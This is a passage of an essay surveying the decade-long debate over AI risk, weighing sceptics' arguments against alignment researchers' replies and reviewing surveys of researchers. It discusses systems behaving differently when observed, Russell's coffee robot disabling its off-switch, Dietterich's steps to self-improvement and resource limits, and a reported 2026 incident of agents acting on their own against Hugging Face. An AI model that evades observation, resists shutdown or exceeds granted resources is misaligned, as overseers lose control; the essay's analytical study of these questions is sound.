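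They also had somewhat more evidence than Amodei and colleagues about whether problems worsen as models become more capable. Larger language models repeated more human misconceptions, and models sometimes gave worse answers than they were able to give. This is consistent with a misspecified goal, since training a model to continue human text does not specifically reward truth. The evidence covers only one objective and one family of models, so it does not establish a general law. Larger models had also acquired abilities that nobody had explicitly trained them for, such as arithmetic, so designers could not be sure what the models they deployed could do.

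Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that a system may behave differently when it is being watched, a possibility Dietterich and Horvitz had overlooked in their 2015 monitoring layer. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being observed and "play dead", then behaved differently once the observation ended. Volkswagen built cars that detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Neither example involves a trained AI model, and Hendrycks and colleagues offered them only as reasons to think that covert behaviour was conceivable. They suggested deliberately hiding faults in models to see whether detectors find them.

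## The arguments against superintelligence scenarios, and the replies

In 2015 the doubters were responding to the intelligence explosion that Bostrom had described, a simpler scenario than machines that hide their behaviour from overseers, which they hardly discussed. They thought that computational limits would slow an intelligence explosion, that people would decide how much power to hand over, that intelligence does not give a machine a will of its own, and that the danger was in any case too distant to work on. Few relied on all four reasons, and some conceded more than their public remarks suggested.

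### What each of them believed

Dietterich and Horvitz shifted slightly during 2015. In January they wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. In October, in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, they left that phrase out and wrote that runaway self-improvement conflicts with what computer scientists understand about the limits of algorithms. But they added that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work and that self-design might still produce "significant jumps in competencies", and they wanted the question studied.

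Dietterich went into more detail on his own in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), written when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He answered that an intelligence explosion would not happen by accident, but that nobody could rule one out.

Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, answered the same question. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, Norvig (2015) agreed with the pessimists that nobody knows how to build large AI systems safely and reliably, but he thought this was equally true of large systems without AI. He pointed out that the framers of the US Constitution also specified the wrong goals, and that over 600,000 people died before the 13th Amendment corrected the error. His main worries about future AI were unemployment and inequality.

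Michael Littman of Brown University called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction". Polhemus (2015) summarised his article in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*. Ng, by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, saw no way for the software he worked on to "turn evil". In a Facebook post of February 2016, LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, and at least a few decades away if there was any risk at all. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced and answered the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*.

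Etzioni argued that the popular fear came from confusing intelligence with autonomy. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a computer scientist's critical survey of objections, describes him as an early leader in AI safety.

### Computational complexity

The difficulty of some problems grows much faster than their size. Suppose a computer must set n on-off switches to satisfy a list of constraints, and can do no better than try every combination. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional switch doubles the work. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

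Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. It is one of many "NP-hard" problems. Nobody has found a method for solving these problems that avoids this kind of growth in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. Dietterich wrote in his Edge essay that virtually all interesting inference problems are NP-hard, including finding the best strategy in a game, proving theorems and working out the structure of a molecule.

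If so, self-improving machines should gain little from greater speed. Even if each generation were ten times faster than the last, the largest problem it could solve by brute force would be only three or four switches larger. Littman tested the idea of "runaway intelligence" against the same theory. Norvig wrote that a wide class of problems is "completely resistant to intelligence", because no amount of cleverness makes up for the missing computing power.

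LeCun still thinks in these terms. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program. Its makers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, hoped to solve any problem by searching for an answer and checking it. According to LeCun, they had not realised that the search is usually intractable.

Dietterich's own presidential address contains the best evidence against the complexity argument. It includes a graph of the largest satisfiability problems that programs could solve in a fixed time. The limit rose from about 1,000 constraints in 1998 to about 1,000,000 in 2010. If every extra constraint had doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could have handled only about ten more. Dietterich credited the improvement to many innovations in algorithms. Poker programs advanced even further. Between 2003 and 2014, the size of the games they could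 process correctly grew by eight orders of magnitude. Faster hardware accounted for three of these, and better methods accounted for the remaining factor of about 100,000.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. The satisfiability problems that engineers want to solve, such as those for checking chip designs, contain regularities that a good algorithm can exploit. Dietterich had allowed for this in his Edge essay. He called such regularities "simplifying structures" and said any intelligence explosion would require the repeated discovery of new ones. He added that few computer scientists would claim their research had reached its limits. His position is therefore consistent, but much weaker than the claim that complexity makes runaway improvement impossible.

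The satisfiability record does not show that an explosion is likely, either. Human researchers took twelve years to find those algorithms. The size of the solvable problems doubled about every 14 months, which is fast but steady, and nothing in the graph guarantees that there will always be more shortcuts to find.

The complexity argument also has a gap, because Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with people, who face the same limits. A chess program can beat everyone alive without solving chess. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala separated the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could get there. Complexity theory does not settle either question, but it does give a good reason to doubt that faster hardware alone would produce an intelligence explosion.

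Norvig's second point does not depend on NP-hardness. He had recently spent an hour reading news about the Middle East and thinking about it without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind like his running a thousand times faster would have failed too. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a "monolithic superpower", but a machine could do a great deal of harm without being able to solve such problems.

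### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

Dietterich disliked the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which suggested to him that AI researchers were stockpiling a kind of "Smartonium" that would go off once enough of it was in one place. He thought that somebody would have to build a very particular kind of system, one that repeats four steps:

1. It conducts experiments on the world, because otherwise it cannot get beyond what people already know.
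2. It discovers new simplifying structures in the results, which make intractable problems tractable.
3. It uses these discoveries to design and build new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It grants those new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through the same steps themselves.

He thought experiments and automated design were already feasible, since "automated scientists" existed and programs had designed algorithms several times. He knew of no system that had given its own creations autonomy and resources, the only step he considered dangerous. Nearly all the "offspring" would fail, as most new devices do at first, but with enough repetitions and variation one line might keep improving.

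Dietterich then considered how to stop the process. He did not expect the discoveries to dry up. Governments could regulate research on machines that design computing methods, but such rules would be hard to enforce, and similar proposals for synthetic biology had not been adopted. He settled on limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on to what it designs. Some people had objected that a "devious" system might talk its overseers into giving it more. Dietterich thought this made great science fiction, but wrote that in practice "it is easy to limit the resources that a new system is permitted ...", and that engineers do it every day when they test new devices.

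The four steps are useful because they locate the danger in a decision that people make. The essay's weakest claim is that resources are easy to limit. Engineers' everyday experience comes from devices that have no use for extra resources, but a system that pursues a goal may well have a use for them. It is also hard to separate designing a system from granting it resources, because testing a new algorithm requires giving it some computing power. And the people who set the limits may have reasons to relax them. Richard Mallah made a related point in a 2019 Facebook exchange among AI researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said there are strong social and economic pressures to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

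By 2026 AI developers had put parts of this process in place. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure should be read with some caution. Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, which would be one of the first signs that the steps had begun to speed one another up.

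On this evidence, AI systems partly carry out the first and third steps, at least in software, where an experiment only requires running a program. The second step is harder to judge. On 12 October 2026, LeCun told reporters in Seoul that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He meant this as reassurance, but the exceptions weaken his case, because Dietterich had named mathematics as a field where reasoning alone can extend knowledge, and new algorithms are software. Nobody has shown that machines can repeatedly find important new structures, as the essay requires.

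The fourth step remains largely unmet, since people still supervise the systems and decide how much computing power they get. Dietterich's claim that engineers find such limits easy to impose has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents acted on their own against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun blamed the people who had failed to isolate the agents properly. He may be right about the cause, but engineers at a leading laboratory still did not manage to impose such limits.

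### Intelligence and autonomy

In a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, Etzioni wrote that the dystopian vision is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy." People assume, he argued, that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will. LeCun drew the same distinction between intelligence and autonomy in Popular Science in 2015. Ng made the argument in terms of consciousness, and said that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to building it.

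This was correct about existing software. A route planner can find a better way across town than a taxi driver can, and it has no desires. LeCun later gave an evolutionary reason to expect the same of more capable machines. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, traced the urge to dominate others to a survival instinct that animals evolved and AI never needed to evolve.

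Alignment researchers replied that a machine can be dangerous without a will of its own if it has a goal that somebody gave it and enough freedom to pursue it. Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI, and he quoted Russell's description of the problem. If a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the other variables, which may include things people care about, to extreme values.

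Russell gave a sharper example in the 2019 exchange, when he answered LeCun and Zador directly. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, with some probability p, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If a successful delivery is worth 1, and switching off is the only thing that can go wrong, then

expected reward without the button = 1 − p, and with the button = 1.

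The optimal plan therefore includes pressing the button, however small p is. Russell had not included any fear of death, hatred or desire for power.

Zador objected that disabling people is risky, because they retaliate. If that risk is modeled as a penalty c for pressing the button, the robot presses it only when p is greater than c. Russell answered that he was discussing the problem as he had defined it. He had shown that self-protection can follow from an ordinary goal without any survival instinct, which refutes the argument that machines are safe because they lack one. But Zador was right that the risk of retaliation matters, and Russell had not shown that pressing the button would be worthwhile for a real robot.

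LeCun gave five answers in the same debate. First, the robot has no further reason to protect itself once the coffee arrives. Second, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a very powerful machine's objective. Third, they would have to be incompetent not to keep a way of adding more. Fourth, even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person. Fifth, a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. LeCun had suggested this last idea in a 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious, but he repeated it in 2019 without the disclaimer.

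The answer about finished tasks works for the coffee example, but not for a goal without an end, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another participant had raised. On safeguards, LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion, which he took to show that people can change a bad objective when problems appear. Russell took the same facts as proof of his point, because capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. Facebook's history supports both of them, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement, because the system had no means of resisting the change.

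LeCun suggested that if machines become too clever for people to set their objectives, equally powerful machines could set them instead. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating and had pioneered deep learning alongside LeCun, replied that machines trained to judge other machines tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed judge does badly, for example by producing the same output over and over. He thought the alignment problem might well be solvable. In his summary, LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving it, but Russell would not accept even a 0.1 percent risk to human survival.

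*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a later philosophy paper, challenges part of the alignment side's reasoning, the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goal. It argues that an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take a necessary means to any goal it still has. If this is right, a machine might accept a new goal without being irrational, which would weaken the explanation that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave for resistance to correction. The objection does not affect the coffee robot example, because that robot keeps its goal throughout and only avoids being switched off.

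Etzioni was therefore right that intelligence does not create a will, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on the claim he was answering. His distinction also fits Dietterich's four steps fairly well. Both men treated autonomy as separate from intelligence and as something people may grant or withhold. Etzioni found this reassuring, while Dietterich concluded that people must not grant autonomy to systems they do not understand and cannot control. Both views face the difficulty that autonomy is useful. According to Skeptic, a highly capable and general problem-solving machine would function like an agent in its own right. Somebody who wants a hard problem solved will usually prefer a machine that keeps working to one that stops for permission at every step.

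### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng gave the best-known version of the argument from distance in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in early 2015. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding there may be a pressing problem hundreds of years from now, if people have settled the planet, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. He was still using it a year later, according to an account of his views from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Each time he added that job losses were the real concern.

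The joke implies that dangerous AI is very far off and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Ng had a serious reason for the first claim. He told Splinter that translation programs had been trained on almost every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. People must therefore learn in a very different way. He told Fortune (2015) that nearly all current progress came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to map inputs to outputs. He thought this was a very narrow form of learning and that nobody had yet found the right ideas for other forms.

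These were reasonable observations, but the gap he pointed to soon narrowed. By the time Dietterich printed his address in 2017, neural networks had greatly reduced the gap between machine and human translation, though it was still substantial. The word error rate of Google's speech recogniser had fallen from 23 percent in 2013 to 8 percent in 2015. These gains did not amount to general intelligence, and Dietterich did not claim that they did, but they show how quickly a specific obstacle can shrink. LeCun, who had expected machines to learn about the world mainly by predicting video, admitted in *Learning Abstractions* that he was surprised how well simple prediction worked for text.

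Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review in 2016 to the argument that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change. They added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close, and that Russell himself expected it to take more than 25 years. They also drew a comparison with nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction.

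The climate comparison is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a danger only because it is distant. It is a weaker reply to Ng, because people in 2016 knew what causes climate change and what would reduce it, and he denied that anyone knew as much about dangerous AI. The Rutherford story shows that a leading expert can turn out, overnight, to be badly wrong about his own field. But Dafoe and Russell chose it because it turned out that way. Physicists have also promised things that took far longer than they expected, and one case doesn't establish how often experts err in either direction.

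Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should use data to judge the risk and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences.

The two sides disagreed less about dates than the quarrel implies. Muehlhauser thought LeCun was probably right that any danger was a few decades away, and complained only that LeCun phrased this as though he were disagreeing with someone. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), a forum discussion of Ng's remark, one participant said that alignment researchers were uncertain about the timing and thought nobody should be confident that we have all the time we need. Russell's argument, as quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*,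 gives no date. He argued that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that people should therefore ask what they can do now.

Yampolskiy pointed out that whether to start early also depends on how long the safety work takes. If dangerous AI is 40 years away, researchers can wait 30 years to start work that takes ten, but they are already late if it takes 50. Ng estimated only the time until dangerous AI, and nobody had a good estimate of how long the safety work would take, so this argument cannot show that the work was urgent. Still, "hundreds of years" would have to be a fairly reliable estimate to justify doing nothing, and Ng himself hedged it with "maybe" and "I don't know".

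Ng's claim that nobody could do productive safety work was outdated within eighteen months. By then Amodei and his colleagues had published a list of problems that researchers could study on ordinary learning systems, and others soon built tests for them. His point still holds to some extent for questions that concern only machines far more capable than people, since no such machine existed to experiment on.

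### Ten years later

LeCun has become firmer in his doubts. According to one participant in the discussion of Ng's remark, LeCun agreed with Musk in a talk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, and thought people should already be discussing them. By October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also called Dario Amodei "deluded". Amodei, one of the six researchers behind *Concrete Problems*, now runs Anthropic and has called for slower development of the most capable models.

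LeCun's reasons have changed less than his tone. In Seoul he told reporters that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that a month earlier, at Sciences Po in Paris, he argued that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. But he told Manyika that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science, and that "we will still be their boss". He expects AI systems to work for scientists much as doctoral students work for a supervisor, except that students are meant to become autonomous eventually.

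Bengio, by contrast, has become more worried. In early 2015 Popular Science presented him and other researchers as unworried, although he did not dismiss the longer-term future. By 2019 he found it hard "to completely deny" that machines might one day outwit people's attempts to give them harmless objectives, but he did not expect this soon and thought researchers might find solutions. CBS News quotes his current warning in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). He and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research, so their disagreement can hardly come from one of them not understanding the technology.

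The dispute would also remain unsettled if LeCun's doubts about language models proved correct. He is working on a different design, in which a machine learns a model of the world, receives a target state, and searches for a sequence of actions to reach it. Such a machine pursues a goal by optimisation, as Russell's coffee robot does. Its safety would depend on whether LeCun was right in 2019 that designers will put the right safeguards into the objective and be able to change it when they find a mistake.

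## What surveys of AI researchers showed

The doubters often spoke as if most of their colleagues agreed with them, and in 2016 Etzioni ran a survey to try to show this. The results support his view of when superintelligence might arrive, but he did not ask about danger. Researchers who did ask found more worry than he suggested.

### Etzioni and the Fellows

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who have usually made significant contributions to AI for at least ten years. Eighty replied (41 percent), according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) names Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among the respondents.

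Etzioni asked a single question. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The Fellows had four answers to choose from:

- In the next 10 years: 0 percent
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent (6 people)
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 percent (54 people)
- Never: 25 percent (20 people)

Adding the last two answers gives 92.5 percent who did not expect superintelligence within 25 years. Etzioni read the result this way in an article headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But 75 percent of the same Fellows expected superintelligence some day. Both totals include the 54 people who expected it, but not within 25 years. In a reply in MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell argued that the same answers would equally support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent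 AI is inevitable". That headline overstates the result too, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked anybody whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, despite his warnings about the danger. Bostrom also thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates.

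The four answer choices also grouped very different views together. A Fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably still have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in the year 3000.

In his published response, Etzioni said that his article offered "unique data on this topic". He did not address the survey's lack of a question about danger, or explain how Russell's answer could count as evidence that experts saw no threat. AI Impacts lists the article under a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but the Fellows had not said that either.

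### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Etzioni was responding to a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book, and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked people to assume that such a machine would exist and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

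| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance (median) | On balance bad (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
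| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom's respondents overall put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. This figure depends heavily on the first two groups, who supplied 115 of the 170 replies and had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The most-cited authors put the chance at 21 percent. Etzioni therefore had good reason to survey established researchers separately. Even so, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

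The most-cited authors broadly agreed with Etzioni's Fellows on timing. They gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and only a 50 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. Anyone with those expectations would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey.

### The machine learning authors of 2016

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran the project's own survey, the third, with four colleagues, including Dafoe. They wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning venues, and 352 replied, a response rate somewhat above the 15 percent Grace obtained in a later round. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used a more demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

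The researchers divided 100 percent among five outcomes, much as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent. Most machine learning authors seem to have agreed with Dietterich and Horvitz that the risk of losing control was "far in the future", but a 5 percent chance of something like extinction is larger than the "very small" risk the two had described.

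The surveyed researchers also agreed with the doubters that a sudden jump was unlikely. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence arriving, and a 50 percent chance within thirty years.

Grace and her colleagues showed respondents Russell's argument that a machine may push variables left out of its objective to extreme values. Two thirds called this at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. AI Impacts summarised these answers as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, which is too generous because most respondents thought other work was more valuable at the time. Russell's passage also compares the problem to the sorcerer's apprentice,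 as Dietterich and Horvitz had done, so respondents could agree with it without believing in an intelligence explosion.

Nearly half of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 11 percent thought its priority was already too high. The question defined safety research broadly, with examples that included formal verification and making learning systems easier to interpret, as well as long-term existential risk. Dietterich could have answered "more" solely to support his own agenda. The result is good evidence of general support for safety work, but it does not show which kind researchers wanted.

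### Who answered, and what they were asked

People with known positions in the debate helped run all of these surveys. Bostrom and Dafoe took the danger seriously, while Etzioni and Walsh publicly doubted the alarm. Their choices of sample and question could affect the results even without any dishonesty.

Etzioni surveyed senior researchers, and a quarter of them said "never", perhaps partly because they know the field's history of failed promises. AI Impacts wrote to recent authors, however long they had been in the field. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited authors gave catastrophe a probability of 8 percent, compared with 18 percent for the whole sample. Seniority may not explain this, because members of the Greek association, who weren't chosen for their fame, gave only 6 percent. The larger difference was between these two groups and people who had gone to conferences on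 the theory of AI or on general intelligence, who gave higher estimates.

Self-selection can push results either way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics did the same, the results exaggerate the concern. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and the three who then answered did not give later dates, but they were far too few to settle the matter. An interested audience can also give very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent, before it began, for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had averaged 16.2 percent.

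AI Impacts took more care over response bias than Etzioni or Müller and Bostrom did. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the invitations mention only the future of AI progress and that the project pays participants. In 2023, about 95 percent of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment, so committed worriers did not produce that figure. However, the figure is less useful as a measure of the actual danger because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else.

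The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 40 years. It asked others about particular occupations and then about all occupations, and their median was 90 years. These answers are inconsistent, since machines that can do every task can also do every job. The gap persisted and was more than 69 years in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

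Walsh suspected that enthusiasts for general intelligence had pulled Müller and Bostrom's dates forward, so in early 2017 he put their question to 200 authors from AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The AI authors gave a median of 2061 for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the roboticists 2065. Readers of a news article gave 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's 2040. But enthusiasts cannot account for the whole difference, because the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had answered 2050, which is still earlier than both of Walsh's expert groups. Walsh also asked everyone to judge up to 70 occupations before they gave a date, which may have made them more cautious.

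Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to a question's wording. Grace cites an experiment in which people read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked the ordinary question. She replies that this result has been seen only once, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. This reasonably defends the claim that many researchers see a real risk, but it does not make 5 percent a precise estimate.

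### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times with nearly identical questions. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says the project wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. The project analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

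The combined estimate for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. In eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them. This put human-level AI within the 25 years that Etzioni treated as the foreseeable horizon. The latest estimate for automating every occupation was still 2098, 56 years after the estimate for every task. That gap was smaller than in 2023.

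The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

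The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including that chance moves the date to the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts gave a 50 percent chance by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so that year is roughly 2057. This is 15 years later than AI Impacts' latest figure, even though the panel answered more than a year afterwards. The two groups had different members and used different definitions, and predicting what a panel will say is not quite the same as predicting what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected a report that confused the two by presenting a forecast of panellists' opinions as a plain probability, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

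The panel's shorter-range forecasts may have been too slow. The median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models.

### Whether opinion on danger has moved

Worry about machines taking over is much older than Bostrom's book. Müller and Bostrom cite an early 1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

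In AI Impacts' surveys, the median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. On a separate question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in the latest round, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so the median would have been lower if a few more people had answered 5 percent. Concern has probably grown a little, but much less than the expected dates have moved.

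Support for safety research has grown more clearly, from nearly half of respondents in 2016 to 72 percent. Respondents' main worries were closer to those of Dietterich and Horvitz than to Bostrom's. For the next thirty years, 83 percent saw the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something else. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were also fairly hopeful, with 57.5 percent expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

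Researchers were about evenly divided over how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, 34 percent told AI Impacts that they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34 percent said slower, and 29 percent said at the current pace. Those answers predate the Hugging Face attack and the calls from company heads to slow down. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This may reflect a real change since 2024, but the new survey asked about the most advanced systems rather than AI in general, which could account for part of the increase.

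## Mathematical guarantees and what they assume

Dietterich relied partly on mathematics to judge whether a method makes a system safer, which surveys of researchers' expectations cannot show. His address cites two theorems about systems whose models contain errors, and his group published another in 2018 about objects that a model leaves out. These guarantees depend on assumptions that a car on a public road may not meet.

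### Why the best plan is often fragile

Dietterich illustrated the weakness of ordinary optimisation with a linear program, one of the simplest kinds of planning problem. A planner chooses two quantities, x₁ and x₂, to make a score J(x₁, x₂) as large as possible within two limits:

ax₁ + bx₂ ≤ r and cx₁ + dx₂ ≤ s.

The score rises steadily in one direction, so a planner can improve any plan inside the permitted region by moving it that way until it reaches a limit. The best plan therefore lies on the boundary, usually at a corner where two limits meet. But the planner's limits depend on estimates of a, b, c, d, r and s. If one of these estimates is slightly off, a plan on the boundary may break the real limit.

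Suppose a robot loads crates into a goods lift that can carry 1,000 kg, and each crate is supposed to weigh 100 kg. The best plan is to load ten crates, which uses the full capacity. If one crate weighs 101 kg, the ten crates overload the lift. Loading nine would have left a 100 kg margin for error.

Dietterich's explanation is that the model is most likely to be wrong at the boundary. This is plausible when engineers have little experience of a system near its limits, but the lift example shows that the problem can arise even when the model is no less accurate there. The robot's estimate of a crate's weight is no worse for the tenth crate than for the ninth, but an error does more harm when the lift has no spare capacity left. Dietterich claimed only that the optimum often lies on the boundary, and a score can also peak inside the permitted region.

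Machine learning has a version of the same problem. A flexible model that fits its training examples as closely as possible will partly memorise them and do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, slides for a talk on the same theme, Dietterich (2017) drew a lesson from evolution: "You can't overfit if you don't optimize". Engineers can hardly give up optimisation, though, and his four ideas for known unknowns all keep it but add some caution.

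### A game against a budgeted adversary

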